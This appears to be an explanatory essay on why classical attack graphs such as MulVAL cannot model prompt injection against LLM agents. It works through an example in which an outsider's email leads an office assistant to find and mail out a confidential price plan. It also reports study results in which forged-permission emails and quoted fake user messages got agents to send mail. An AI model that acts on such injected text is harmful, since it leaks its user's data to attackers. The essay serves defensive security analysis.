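# Why traditional attack graphs struggle to model attacks on large language model components

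## What is an attack graph, and what is an LLM component?

An attack graph is a directed graph of the steps by which an attacker can move from some initial access to a goal. Security analysts build one for a particular computer network by entering its machines, connections and known weaknesses. The graph then shows the routes by which an outsider could reach, say, the customer database. The technique dates from the 1990s, and its best-known tools assume that programs run on machines, have catalogued flaws, and act under named accounts. Large language models (LLMs), programs that generate text in response to text, fit those assumptions badly. Companies now connect them to mailboxes, file stores and databases, where an attacker may be able to steer them with an ordinary sentence. This section starts with classical attack graphs because their assumptions determine how much of the method still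 works for LLMs.

### Why analysts chain flaws together

A vulnerability scanner inspects a machine and lists its flaws, but the list alone doesn't show an administrator which ones matter. In *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (1998), Phillips and Swiler criticized existing scanners because they didn't check whether all the conditions for a complete attack held or identify linked attacks, which can do more harm together than any one of them alone.

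*Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (Singhal and Ou, 2011) works through an example of a small network with a web server and, behind a second firewall, a database server. The outer firewall lets anyone on the internet reach the web server on its web port, and the inner firewall lets only the web server talk to the database. Each server has one known software flaw, listed in the public CVE catalogue. The web server runs Apache with an error in the module that rewrites web addresses (CVE-2006-3747), and the database server runs a flawed version of MySQL (CVE-2009-2446).

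The attacker starts on the internet. The outer firewall allows web traffic, so the attacker can send the web server a crafted request that exploits the Apache flaw and lets the attacker run code there under the account `apache`. The inner firewall allows traffic from the web server, so the attacker can now reach the database port from there, exploit the MySQL flaw, and run code on the database server as `root`, the account with full control.

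Neither flaw alone amounts to this. The MySQL flaw scores 8.5 out of 10 on the industry's standard severity scale and the Apache flaw scores 7.6, but an attacker on the internet can't reach MySQL without first compromising the web server. An administrator with time to fix only one flaw might go by the scores and patch MySQL, which would protect the database but leave the web server exposed, whereas patching Apache would protect both.

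In a larger network, an attacker can take more than one route. Singhal and Ou then added the employees' desktop machines, whose browser has a flaw that a malicious web page can trigger. The attacker can now reach the database through the web server or through a secretary who clicks a bad link, and the graph has already grown to 30 nodes.

### From network states to single facts

In Phillips and Swiler's design, each node represented a stage of the attack: the machines the attacker had reached, the level of access on them, and any changes made so far, such as a planted Trojan horse. Each edge represented one action by the attacker or an unwitting helper. A program would build the graph from templates of known attack steps, a file describing the network, and a profile of the attacker's skills and equipment. Because the templates were generic, the program could combine steps from known attacks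 into a sequence nobody had written down, which is still the method's main attraction.

In 2002 Oleg Sheyner and colleagues replaced the purpose-built search with a model checker, a program that tests whether a formal model of a system can reach a state that violates a stated property. A model checker normally stops at the first violation, but Sheyner's group modified one, NuSMV, to return all of them. If the property is that no intruder ever gains root on the database host undetected, the violations together form the attack graph. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) defines an attack graph as a succinct representation of every path that ends with the intruder's success.

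The trouble with this approach is the number of states. A state assigns true or false to every fact in the model, such as whether a port is open or whether the attacker holds root on a host. Each added fact doubles the number of possible states, so *n* facts allow 2ⁿ. *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (Longstaff and Wing, 2004) reprints Sheyner's paper, whose example network had two target hosts and four kinds of attack step. Describing that network took 91 true-or-false facts, which allow 2⁹¹ states, about 2.5 × 10²⁷.

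That figure is an upper limit, since only 101 of the states were reachable, and the tool finished in about five seconds. Adding two hosts, four attack steps and some extra flaws and firewall settings brought the model to 229 facts, and the tool then needed two hours to produce a graph of 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. The checking took five minutes, and assembling the graph took the rest. *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* (Ou, Boyer and McQueen, 2006) reports that the same tool produced a graph with ten million edges for ten hosts with five flaws each.

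Much of this bulk is repetition. Suppose an attacker can directly exploit a flaw in each of ten desktop machines. Because the attacker can compromise them in any order, a graph of states needs 1,024 nodes, one for every subset of compromised machines, and contains 3,628,800 paths to compromising all ten, one for each order. An analyst learns nothing from the order, so ten facts, one per machine, carry the same information.

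This compression depends on monotonicity, the assumption that an attacker never loses a capability after gaining it. The method in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, 2002) is built on this assumption. Formally, no attack step may have a negative precondition, so a step can require that the attacker has a shell on some host but not that the attacker lacks one.

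Under monotonicity, facts are never removed once they are added, so the computation can start with the facts that are true at the outset and build on them. Each round checks every attack step and adds the results of those whose preconditions are already in the set. The process stops when a round adds nothing. With |A| possible facts, there can be at most |A| productive rounds, since each adds at least one fact. A round takes at most |A|·|E| comparisons, where |E| is the number of attack steps, so the total grows as |A|²·|E|. For the model with 229 facts, Ammann and colleagues needed at most 229 nodes.

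Polynomial growth can still be steep. Ou and colleagues conservatively estimate that the work this algorithm does grows with the sixth power of the number of hosts, so doubling the network would multiply the work by 64. That is a large increase, but it is a fixed factor, whereas doubling *n* in an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps squares the total.

Monotonicity is not strictly true, as Ammann and colleagues acknowledged. One of their cases is port forwarding, in which the attacker relays traffic through an intermediate host and uses up a free port on it. Another is an attack that stops the remote-login service `sshd`. They argued that a competent attacker loses nothing that matters in either case, because one port can serve two purposes in turn and anyone with root can usually restart `sshd`. An attacker who gets caught does lose something, but their model leaves that case out. As support,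 they cited a laboratory at their university that had spent more than a year encoding attacks from courses for penetration testers and had found none that fitted the assumption worse than these, though they said this was hardly a guarantee. The laboratory had looked at attacks on hosts and services, and its experience is decent evidence about those.

By the mid-2000s, there were two families of attack graph. *Graph Models for Cybersecurity* (Wachter, 2023) classifies 70 named models, including attack trees, which break a goal down into sub-goals. It distinguishes state-enumeration graphs, where each node represents the condition of the entire network, from dependency graphs, where each node represents a single condition and edges link causes and effects. Ou and colleagues (2006) wrote that a graph of states shows how an attack can happen, while a graph of dependencies shows why it can.

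### MulVAL's language of facts and rules

Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005) introduced MulVAL, the best-known tool for dependency attack graphs. In *Extending Attack Graphs to Represent Cyber-Attacks in Communication Protocols*, Stan, Bitton and colleagues (2019) chose MulVAL as their starting point after a 2013 comparison of academic and commercial tools found it the most extendable and scalable framework.

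MulVAL's input is a program in Datalog, a small logic-programming language. The program contains facts, which are statements about the system, and interaction rules, which connect preconditions to a result. A rule takes the form of a Horn clause, meaning one conclusion followed by a list of conditions:

L₀ :- L₁, …, Lₙ

If L₁ to Lₙ are all true, then L₀ is true. Names that begin with a lowercase letter stand for particular things. Names that begin with a capital letter are variables, which can match anything as long as each variable matches the same thing throughout the rule. Seven facts describe the web-and-database network.

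| What the fact records | In MulVAL's notation |
|---|---|
| The attacker starts on the internet | `attackerLocated(internet)` |
| Internet hosts can reach the web server's web port | `hacl(internet, webServer, httpProtocol, httpPort)` |
| Apache listens on that port under the account `apache` | `networkServiceInfo(webServer, httpd, httpProtocol, httpPort, apache)` |
| Apache has a remotely exploitable flaw that yields its privileges | `vulExists(webServer, 'CVE-2006-3747', httpd, remote, privEscalation)` |
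| The web server can reach the database port | `hacl(webServer, dbServer, dbProtocol, dbPort)` |
| MySQL listens on that port as `root` | `networkServiceInfo(dbServer, mySQL, dbProtocol, dbPort, root)` |
| MySQL has a flaw of the same type | `vulExists(dbServer, 'CVE-2009-2446', mySQL, remote, privEscalation)` |

The predicate `hacl` stands for host access-control list, a table of which machines may connect to which others. In the 2005 design, scanners on each host report its services and flaws, a firewall-management tool supplies the connections, and the administrator enters by hand who holds each account.

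The rule for a remote exploit, with variables renamed for readability, is this:

```
execCode(Host, Account) :-
    netAccess(Host, Protocol, Port),
    networkServiceInfo(Host, Program, Protocol, Port, Account),
    vulExists(Host, FlawID, Program, remote, privEscalation).
```

If an attacker can send traffic to a port on a host, and the program listening on that port has a remotely exploitable flaw that yields its privileges, the attacker can run code on the host under the program's account.

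To see how the rule works, suppose the engine has already used a simpler rule for direct network access to combine the first two facts in the table and conclude `netAccess(webServer, httpProtocol, httpPort)`. This matches the first condition and fixes `Host` as `webServer`, along with the protocol and port. The next condition requires a service on that host and port. The third fact matches it, fixing `Program` as `httpd` and `Account` as `apache`. The last condition requires a flaw in `httpd` on `webServer`, which the fourth fact provides. All three conditions hold, so the engine adds the fact `execCode(webServer, apache)`.

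Another rule turns that foothold into reach:

```
netAccess(Target, Protocol, Port) :-
    execCode(Foothold, Account),
    hacl(Foothold, Target, Protocol, Port).
```

When `Foothold` is the web server and `Target` is the database server, the engine derives that the attacker can access the database port. The remote-exploit rule then applies again and yields `execCode(dbServer, root)`, the attacker's goal.

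The same rule applied to both Apache and MySQL because it names neither. Ou and colleagues put attack methods in the rules and individual flaws in the data, so a newly published flaw requires a new fact but usually no new rule. Their whole rule set was 393 lines long, and on a 2005 desktop computer the engine analyzed 2,000 simulated hosts in 15.8 seconds. According to the 2006 paper, the engine is fast because no rule involves more than two freely varying hosts, so *N* hosts allow on the order of *N*² rule applications.

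That later paper also added attack graphs to MulVAL. The engine logs every successful application of a rule, and a second program turns the log into a logical attack graph with three types of node. A primitive fact node is a fact from the input. A derivation node is one application of a rule. It links a conclusion to the conditions behind it and works as a logical AND, since every condition must hold. A derived fact node is a conclusion, such as `execCode(webServer, apache)`, and works as a logical OR, since one derivation is enough. The graph for the web-and-database network has seven primitive facts, four derived facts and four derivations. When the employees' desktops are added to the network, the fact that the attacker can reach the database port has two derivations, one through the web server and one through a desktop, so it remains true if only one is blocked.

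The original rules covered flaws that give an attacker privileges or disable a service, which made up 169 of the 202 formally defined Red Hat Linux flaws at the time. They did not cover flaws that only leak or corrupt information, because the flaw database did not record precisely which information was affected. Stan and colleagues pointed out that the rules also missed attacks on network protocols, and added predicates and rules to cover them. Researchers have since tried to add rules for LLM agents as well.

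### What the classical graph takes for granted

Most of the method's assumptions are visible in the syntax. Five of them bear on language models.

1. Somebody can list the flaws. The exploit rule fires only if there is a `vulExists` fact to match, which means that someone has found the flaw, described it and entered it in a catalogue. MulVAL can ask what would happen if an unknown flaw turned up tomorrow, but it does so by inserting invented flaws into each known program in turn. (For 1,000 hosts and 20 kinds of program this took 12 seconds with one invented flaw and 273 seconds with two.) Janse van Rensburg (2018), in *Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs on Computer Networks*, warned that a single missing flaw can have a significant effect on the graph and on any conclusion from it, and counted the dependence on complete data among the reasons why there is so little sign of practitioners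 adopting the method.

2. A step works whenever its preconditions hold. Datalog has no word for "usually". Singhal and Ou called this a limitation even for ordinary software: the catalogue entry for the Apache flaw promises only that an attacker could "possibly execute arbitrary code". Their remedy was to attach a probability to each step, estimated from how hard the flaw is to exploit.

3. Privileges are explicit. Every service runs under an account that its fact names, and an attacker who takes over the service gets that account. In the exploit rule the variable `Account` passes straight from the condition to the conclusion.

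4. The analyst knows the connections in advance. The `hacl` facts are a snapshot from before the analysis starts. Ou and colleagues conceded in 2005 that on wireless networks, or where firewall rules depend on who has logged in, no administrator could reasonably write the list by hand, and they looked to automatic tools to generate it.

5. The attacker never loses a capability. This is monotonicity again. Datalog builds it in, because the engine only ever adds facts.

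For a room full of servers these are sensible simplifications, and the sources above defend most of them openly.

### The LLM component and its loop

A language model takes text and computes the probability of every possible next fragment. Software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the output is complete. The choice is usually partly random, so the same input can lead to different outputs. The model by itself only produces text.

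An LLM component is a language model together with the prompts, retrieved text, memory and tools that an application connects to it. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions. The application may also retrieve documents to help with a question, keep a memory of earlier sessions, and provide tools, which are functions the model can call for tasks such as searching files or sending mail. The context is all the text the model receives when it produces an output.

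Some LLM components only answer questions, but an agent chooses and carries out actions through tools over several steps. For example, an employee asks a mail assistant which supplier invoices are due this week. The application builds a context from the developer's instructions, a description of each available tool, and the employee's request. The model first outputs a tool call in a fixed format, here the name of a mail-search function and the words to search for. Ordinary program code reads the call, runs the search with whatever credentials the application holds, and appends the result, perhaps the text of five emails, to the context. The model then runs again on the longer context. It may produce another call, to open an attachment or look up a payment, which the code also runs. The loop ends when the model outputs an answer instead of a call, or when the application reaches its step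 limit.

The model's outputs determine that sequence of calls during the task, not in advance, and each output depends on what the previous tool returned. The five emails are now in the same context as the employee's request. Applications can label the source of each piece of text, and developers train models to prioritize some sources, but the model processes all the text as one stream. It has no barrier between instructions and the material they apply to that is as strict as the one a database can keep between a query and the values a user types into it.

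Prompt injection exploits this by using text to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes to the model themselves. For example, a customer might tell a shop's support assistant to ignore its rules and read out someone else's order. In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives in content that the model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page or an email. One of the five supplier emails might contain a sentence asking the assistant to find recent password-reset messages and forward them to an outside address. If the model then outputs a mail search followed by a call to the mail-sending tool with that address, the application will carry out both. The attacker has not logged in to anything, and the mail software has worked as intended.

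The closest classical example is Singhal and Ou's, in which a secretary follows a malicious link. As with the supplier's email, content that an attacker controls reaches a victim inside the network. But the malicious page also relies on a catalogued browser flaw, and a patch removes that flaw from the graph. The supplier's email needs no catalogued flaw, but the model must, on this occasion, treat a sentence in it as an instruction.

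## What happens when an LLM assistant is entered into a classical attack graph?

Suppose a company gives one of its sales managers an office assistant, an LLM agent that runs on the company's office server under her account. It has one tool to read her incoming mail, one to search her files, and one to send mail in her name. An outsider wants next year's price plan, which is among those files, and sends her an email that includes a paragraph of instructions for the assistant to find the plan and mail it to an outside address. The next morning she asks the assistant to summarize her new mail. It fetches the email, the paragraph enters the context, and the model outputs a search for the price plan, followed by a call to the mail-sending tool with the document attached. The application carries out both calls.

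### The assistant as a server

The obvious way to model this attack in MulVAL is to treat the assistant like any other program, as a service with an open port and any flaws scanners find. If they find none, seven facts describe the system.

| What the fact records | In MulVAL's notation |
|---|---|
| The attacker starts on the internet | `attackerLocated(internet)` |
| Anyone on the internet can deliver mail to the company | `hacl(internet, mailServer, smtpProtocol, smtpPort)` |
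| The mail program listens for it under the account `mail` | `networkServiceInfo(mailServer, mailProgram, smtpProtocol, smtpPort, mail)` |
| The mail server can send mail out again | `hacl(mailServer, internet, smtpProtocol, smtpPort)` |
| The office server can fetch and submit mail | `hacl(officeServer, mailServer, mailProtocol, mailPort)` |
| The manager's computer can reach the assistant | `hacl(ownerPC, officeServer, httpProtocol, httpPort)` |
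| The assistant listens there under the manager's account | `networkServiceInfo(officeServer, assistant, httpProtocol, httpPort, owner)` |

The attacker's goal is to read the plan, which in MulVAL's terms means making `accessFile(officeServer, read, pricePlan)` true. From the first two facts the engine derives that the outsider can send traffic to the mail server. It then tries the remote-exploit rule on the mail program:

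```
execCode(mailServer, mail) :-
    netAccess(mailServer, smtpProtocol, smtpPort),          % holds
    networkServiceInfo(mailServer, mailProgram,
                       smtpProtocol, smtpPort, mail),       % holds
    vulExists(mailServer, FlawID, mailProgram,
              remote, privEscalation).                      % no such fact
```

Nothing matches the last condition, so the rule doesn't fire. Without code running on the mail server, the outsider can't use it to reach anything else. For the assistant's own service, the rule fails at the first condition because only the manager's computer can connect to that port. MulVAL allows a hypothetical flaw to be added to the assistant, but the rule would still fail because the outsider couldn't reach the port.

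The engine stops after one derivation and finds no route to the price plan, which would probably give an administrator false reassurance. All seven facts are correct, but the attack works because text in the inbox can affect what the assistant does next, and no fact records this. The `hacl` facts cover only connections, and the attack uses only connections that the firewalls are supposed to allow. The office server itself opens the connection to collect the mail.

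The network extension by Stan and colleagues comes closer, because it includes a `dataFlow` predicate for application data such as an email in transit. An analyst could use the predicate to record that the outsider's message travels to the manager's mailbox. But the attacks they modelled, such as spoofing and man-in-the-middle, interfere with the communication or its endpoints, whereas the price-plan email arrives exactly as the outsider wrote it.

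### The assistant as a compromised machine

A more cautious analyst might decide that any assistant that reads outsiders' text is already under their control. Ou and colleagues built MulVAL to load extra rule files alongside the default ones, so this takes one new rule:

```
execCode(Host, Account) :-
    assistantRuns(Host, Account),
    assistantReads(Host, Source),
    outsiderCanWrite(Source).
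```

Three more facts record that the assistant runs on the office server as `owner`, that it reads the inbox, and that outsiders can write to the inbox. The engine now derives `execCode(officeServer, owner)`. The manager's account can read the price plan and the office server can connect to the mail server, so the graph now includes the attack, in which the outsider reads the plan and sends mail from inside.

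The engine also derives much more. *A logic-programming approach to network security analysis* (Ou, 2005), the doctoral thesis behind MulVAL, lists the default rules in an appendix. Under one of them, an attacker who can write to any file on a host can plant a Trojan horse there and gain `root`. The manager's account can certainly write to some file, so the engine adds `execCode(officeServer, root)`. Under another rule, an attacker with `root` on a host can steal the credentials of everyone with an account there. The engine therefore derives that the outsider can use the accounts of all the manager's colleagues on that server, as well as their accounts on any other machine whose login service the outsider can now reach. It derives all of this from one email to an assistant that can only read mail, search files and send mail.

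The analyst can prevent this cascade by choosing a narrower conclusion than `execCode`, for example that the outsider can trigger any of the assistant's three tools. This is an improvement, but the rule still treats every email as successful. The graph is the same whether an email works on every second attempt or once in ten thousand, and whether a path needs one bad tool call or five in a row. Singhal and Ou noted this limitation for ordinary software, and here it affects every path through the assistant.

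A guardrail is a filter or check on what goes into or comes out of a model. Suppose the company installs one that stops nine out of ten malicious emails. Ou allows a rule to require that an input fact be absent, so the analyst could add the condition `not guardrail(Host)`. This would remove the path from the graph, as if the filter stopped every malicious email. If the analyst leaves the condition out, the path stays, as if the company had no filter. The logic can't represent a partly effective filter, so the graph can't help a company compare two filters of different quality.

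Ou might reply that the exaggeration is deliberate, since several of the default rules assume the worst case. The rule about stolen credentials, for instance, ignores the chance that a vigilant user avoids the theft. Ou accepted the resulting false alarms because worst-case rules keep the reasoning simple and leave the administrator to judge whether a path is realistic. This tradeoff is reasonable when the doubtful steps are scattered around the graph. But with the office assistant, the doubtful step comes first on every path, so the whole result depends on how the administrator judges that one step.

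### Is the assistant just a careless user?

Someone who knows MulVAL well could object that both encodings are straw men, and that the assistant could instead be entered as a fallible, persuadable employee. Attack graphs have included employees who open things they shouldn't from early on.

MulVAL does have a predicate for such people, `incompetent(P)`, which marks a person whose carelessness an attacker can use. Ou expected the administrator to supply the classification, with ordinary employees usually counting as incompetent and system administrators as competent. Two default rules use the predicate. With the variables renamed, the first covers programs such as browsers and mail readers:

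```
execCode(Attacker, Host, Account) :-
    malicious(Attacker),
    vulExists(Host, Program, remoteExploit, privEscalation),
    clientProgram(Host, Program),
    incompetent(Victim),
    hasAccount(Victim, Host, Account).
```

The other covers weak passwords, unprotected keys and social engineering:

```
principalCompromised(Victim, Attacker) :-
    incompetent(Victim),
    malicious(Attacker).
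```

The best evidence for the objection is the password rule, which needs no software flaw. *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (Tayouri, Baum and colleagues, 2022) includes a complete graph in which an attacker runs code on a server through its remote-login service because one account holder is careless. The graph contains no `vulExists` fact, so classical graphs are not limited to representing catalogued bugs.

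An analyst can test the objection by adding `incompetent(assistant)` to the facts, giving the assistant the manager's account on the office server, and listing its mail reader as a client program. The rule for client programs fails, again because there is no `vulExists` fact. A later version of the rules, which Singhal and Ou used in their secretary example, separates being exposed to malicious content from being harmed by it. Its exposure rules are about websites, but an analyst could easily write one for mail, and the graph would then correctly show the outsider's text reaching the assistant. The next step on that path would still require a flaw in the program that displays the text.

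The password rule fires, and the engine derives that the outsider has the assistant's credentials. To use them, the outsider must also reach the office server, for example through a login service, and the firewall prevents that. If the company opened a login service to the internet, the engine would derive a full takeover of the manager's account. But that would be a different attack, logging in with a stolen password. Closing the login port would remove that attack from the graph, but the email attack would still work.

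Neither rule describes a person who does what a stranger asks. If the outsider had posed as an auditor and written to the manager's secretary, who then mailed back the price plan, the default rules would have missed that too. In those rules, a careless person loses control of a machine or a password to the attacker, who then carries out the rest of the attack. The objection is right that persuasion is an old problem, but the old graphs left out the case that matters most for an assistant, in which the victim keeps control of the account and uses it on the attacker's behalf.

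An analyst could add a rule for this, drawing on earlier work on uncertain human behaviour. Singhal and Ou assigned a probability of 0.8 to the step in which the secretary visits a malicious site, and 0.5 to the step in which she visits a compromised one. These were inputs from the analyst, not measurements. In *Aggregating vulnerability metrics in enterprise networks using attack graphs* (2013), Homer, Zhang and colleagues suggested estimating such probabilities by asking administrators how likely their users are to visit a malicious website. They also pointed out that the probability rises over time, since some user will eventually click.

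Such a figure describes the habits of a workforce. It can be crude but still useful, because the attack then depends on a browser flaw whose difficulty experts have scored separately. The attack on the office assistant has no such second step, so the only uncertainty is whether the model follows the paragraph. That depends on the wording, which the outsider can revise, and `incompetent(assistant)` has no argument for the message.

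Assistants' mistakes can also be correlated, whereas a group of employees might make mistakes roughly independently. If the manager's colleagues all have assistants built on the same model, a paragraph that works on one is more likely to work on the rest. Homer and colleagues show how much a shared cause can matter with an example in which an attacker must first succeed at one exploit and can then try any of five others. Each of the six has a 0.5 chance of success. The correct probability of reaching the goal is 0.48, but treating the five routes as independent gives 0.76. Their method adds nodes to represent hidden correlations between exploits, so the classical literature offers a partial remedy if the analyst knows which assistants share a model.

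### What earlier extensions added

A survey by Tayouri and colleagues found 938 publications from 2005 to 2021 that mentioned MulVAL, and 38 that extended it. Twenty-one of the extensions defined new interaction rules, for subjects including cloud computing, infected USB sticks and networked 3D printers. Only one extension, a 2021 paper by Bitton and colleagues, concerned machine learning. It defined more than fifty rules for attacks on machine-learning production systems. The survey covers no LLM office assistants because it ends in 2021, and researchers have since proposed rules for LLM agents in an extension called ATAG. The work up to 2021 shows that people can extend the rule language to a wide range of attacks when they know which conditions make an attack step succeed.

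### Which assumptions failed

Each of the five assumptions behind the classical graph fails somewhere in the office-assistant example.

| Assumption | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| Somebody can list the flaws | The rules for servers and client programs both need a `vulExists` fact, and the email exploits no catalogued flaw. |
| A step works whenever its preconditions hold | The rule that declares the assistant compromised makes every email succeed, and a guardrail can only delete the path or leave it alone. |
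| Privileges are explicit | The rules give the outsider the manager's account. In the actual attack the outsider never holds it, and the assistant acts under it. |
| The analyst knows the connections in advance | The `hacl` facts cover machines. The link from the email to the price plan appears only when the model outputs a search for it. |
| The attacker never loses a capability | `execCode(officeServer, owner)` stays true once the engine has derived it, but the email may stop having any influence once it leaves the context. |

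The example conflicts least with the last assumption, because the outsider needs only two tool calls in a single session. A longer attack would conflict with it more. Ou discusses an attacker who crashes a file server and so can no longer trick anybody into running a Trojan horse stored on it. He assumes that the attacker will choose not to crash the server, which is sensible because the attacker controls that decision. But the outsider doesn't control when the application clears the assistant's context or when the manager deletes the email.

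## Why can an attack written in ordinary language not be listed like a software flaw?

In MulVAL, a `vulExists` fact usually starts as a record in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue. A good record supplies four things an attack graph needs: the product and its vulnerable versions, what the attacker must be able to do beforehand, what the attacker gains, and usually a version that fixes the flaw. A scanner can add the fact by comparing version numbers, and once the administrator installs the patch, the next scan removes it. The graph works out how the flaw combines with others. (At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Saeed Abbasi of the security firm Qualys argued that the records themselves should show more of this.)

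CVE-2026-78379, which GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists with a publication date of August 2026, has all four. The product is Strands Agents Tools, an Amazon package of ready-made tools for agents, in versions before 0.8.5. The attacker must get a crafted prompt to the agent, and can then run any Python code on the agent's host without the human approval the package normally requires. Version 0.8.5 fixes the flaw.

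So a prompt injection can have an ordinary catalogue entry. This one does because a bug in the package let a prompt turn off the approval step by making one tool pass a setting to another. The upgrade fixes the bug but leaves the model as susceptible to malicious prompts as before. The agent may still try to run the attacker's code, but it now needs a person's approval first. The price-plan email exploits no such bug, so a scanner has no flaw to detect.

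### Which prompt injections get a CVE number

The organizations behind the catalogue mostly reserve its numbers for bugs in the software around the model. When the CVE Board (2025) discussed a draft playbook for AI products in October 2025, the working group that wrote it stressed that most problems arise in applications, not in the models. OpenAI (2025) assigns numbers for its own products but excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, and generally excludes flaws on its own servers.

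NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a CVE number should help users identify and repair a particular weakness, but a record of a model's openness to manipulation would apply to every model and come with no patch. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for a model that an attacker has poisoned during training, because the poisoned file is a specific thing people can track.

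New records involving prompt injection still appear under this policy, most recently in October 2026. An earlier one, CVE-2024-3303, listed in GCVE's *CWE 1427*, describes a flaw in the software-development platform GitLab that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, an entry in a project's task tracker. The record lists three ranges of vulnerable versions and a fixed release for each.

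The Common Weakness Enumeration, a companion list that sorts flaws by root cause, puts such flaws in CWE-1427, which covers software that fails to neutralize input when it builds a prompt. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* adds that a different category may fit if the root cause is a third-party source that the application should not have trusted, as can happen with indirect prompt injection. The price-plan email comes from such a source, so even the category made for prompt injection may not fit it.

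### Why SQL injection can be fixed

NVIDIA compares attacks on models with SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a web page changes a database query. The database works as intended, and the fault lies with the application that passes it unsafe text. To see how far the comparison holds, suppose a shop's website looks up orders by pasting a typed name between two quotation marks:

```
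SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'typed text'
```

An attacker types `' OR '1'='1`. The first quotation mark closes the name early, and the query becomes:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '' OR '1'='1'
```

Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns everyone's orders. A parameterized query prevents this. The program sends the database a query with a placeholder for the name, and the database works out the query's structure from that. The typed text arrives separately as the placeholder's value, so it can't add a condition. The database looks for a customer named `' OR '1'='1` and finds none.

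Attackers can write SQL injections in endless ways, just as they can with attacks in ordinary language. A catalogue of software flaws can still cover SQL injections because it lists the unsafe code rather than the attack strings. One entry therefore covers every string that exploits the same unsafe code, and a single patch to that code stops them.

A language model has no such placeholder, which is the central point of *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The model processes everything in its context, including the labels that applications use to mark where each part begins, as one sequence of tokens, or fragments of text. Nothing in the program stops a sentence in the email from affecting the output in the same way as the user's request.

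It would also be hard to decide what belongs on each side of such a barrier. A manager who wants a summary of her mail needs the assistant to understand the requests in it. If she asks the assistant to deal with her invoices, she also wants it to act on some of those requests.

David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can rephrase without limit, and thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. NVIDIA's comparison therefore holds only in part. The application is a sensible place to limit the damage, and some designs keep instructions and data apart, though the assistant can then do less. But no routine patch separates the two in a prompt as the placeholder does in a query. A single entry broad enough to cover every rewording would record only that the product contains a language model.

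### How wording, model and context change the result

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested an email assistant that could send mail. The user had asked only for a task such as a summary, so any message the assistant sent counted as a failure. The attack emails were ordinary business messages with a false claim of permission, for example that company policy already allowed the assistant to send confirmations. None of them contained a command to ignore instructions.

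The wording of the emails made a large difference. The original emails worked against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 0.67% of cases. The researchers then had another copy of the model write new emails and revise them after each failure, which succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. Each scenario allowed three runs of up to 15 emails.

The result also varied by model. The researchers sent the best of these emails, unchanged, to three other models. The emails worked in 92.6% of cases on Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% on GPT-5.2 and 63.3% on GPT-5.4. A catalogue entry for GPT-5.2 would therefore be partly out of date for GPT-5.4, and nobody could tell how far without testing again. A second type of attack, which appealed to the user's interests and was supposed to avoid forged permission, reached 79.0% on GPT-5.2 but rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. (The researchers treat that figure with caution because the attacking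 model often broke its own rules and claimed permission anyway.)

Context makes cataloguing harder still, because the same text can be an attack under one user request and routine business under another. In a test with the open model Llama 3.3 70B, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian kept the emails the same and changed the user's request. When the user wanted only a summary, the model still replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed permission. When the user had asked it to reply, it correctly replied to 97.7% of them. SecAlign, a version of the same model trained to resist prompt injection, replied to 88.2% when the user wanted only a summary, so a model update meant to improve security can make a particular attack work better.

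The researchers also tested two filters that read only the email. They paired each attack email with a harmless one that differed in one clause, such as a remark that an automated reply would be fine. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores were low partly because the researchers had banned the phrases such filters look for. But a better filter would also have difficulty, because the email doesn't contain the user's request.

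### Must agents always fall for it?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without blocking some legitimate requests. They start from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. These norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions under which it may be shared, and an attacker can lie about any of these.

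Suppose an email asks the office assistant for the price plan and mentions that the manager agreed to this by phone. In one case the sender is the company's auditor, and the call took place. In the other, an outsider has invented it. If everything the assistant can see is identical in the two cases, it must send the plan with the same probability *p* in both. It wrongly sends the plan to the outsider with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the auditor with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates add up to

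*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1,

so at least one of them is ½ or more. An assistant that always makes the same choice is always wrong in one of the two cases.

The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the premise that the two cases look identical, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge. Their theorem doesn't show that such a pair exists in every deployment, and a reliable check that tells the cases apart removes the problem. They reply that attackers can invent endless stories, while each kind of check covers only some of them.

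This is plausible for an agent that has to handle all sorts of requests without asking anyone, but less convincing for the price plan. The company doesn't need to verify every story if the manager must approve each file before it leaves. This takes her some time, but she can approve the auditor's request and refuse the outsider's, provided she remembers whom she spoke to.

The experiments are similarly limited because the assistant was instructed to act directly without asking the user and had no means of checking a claim. The most common successful trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it below the new email. A mail program could have checked the quoted message against the user's sent folder. The 96.7% figure is therefore good evidence only about agents that don't check claims.

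Clearer instructions also helped. In 100 other scenarios, a colleague's email combined a permitted internal task with a request to write to an outsider. GPT-5.4 wrote to the outsider in 34% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%, but neither did so once the user had said that external mail needed approval. The same instruction cut GPT-5.2's rate from 65% to 12%. "Always" is therefore too strong for what the paper shows, though its title hedges with "may".

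Even the narrower result means that a conventional catalogue won't work for these attacks. In the auditor example, the difference between an attack and a proper request is whether a phone call took place, and no list of products or phrases can record that.

### Labelling an attack by its parts

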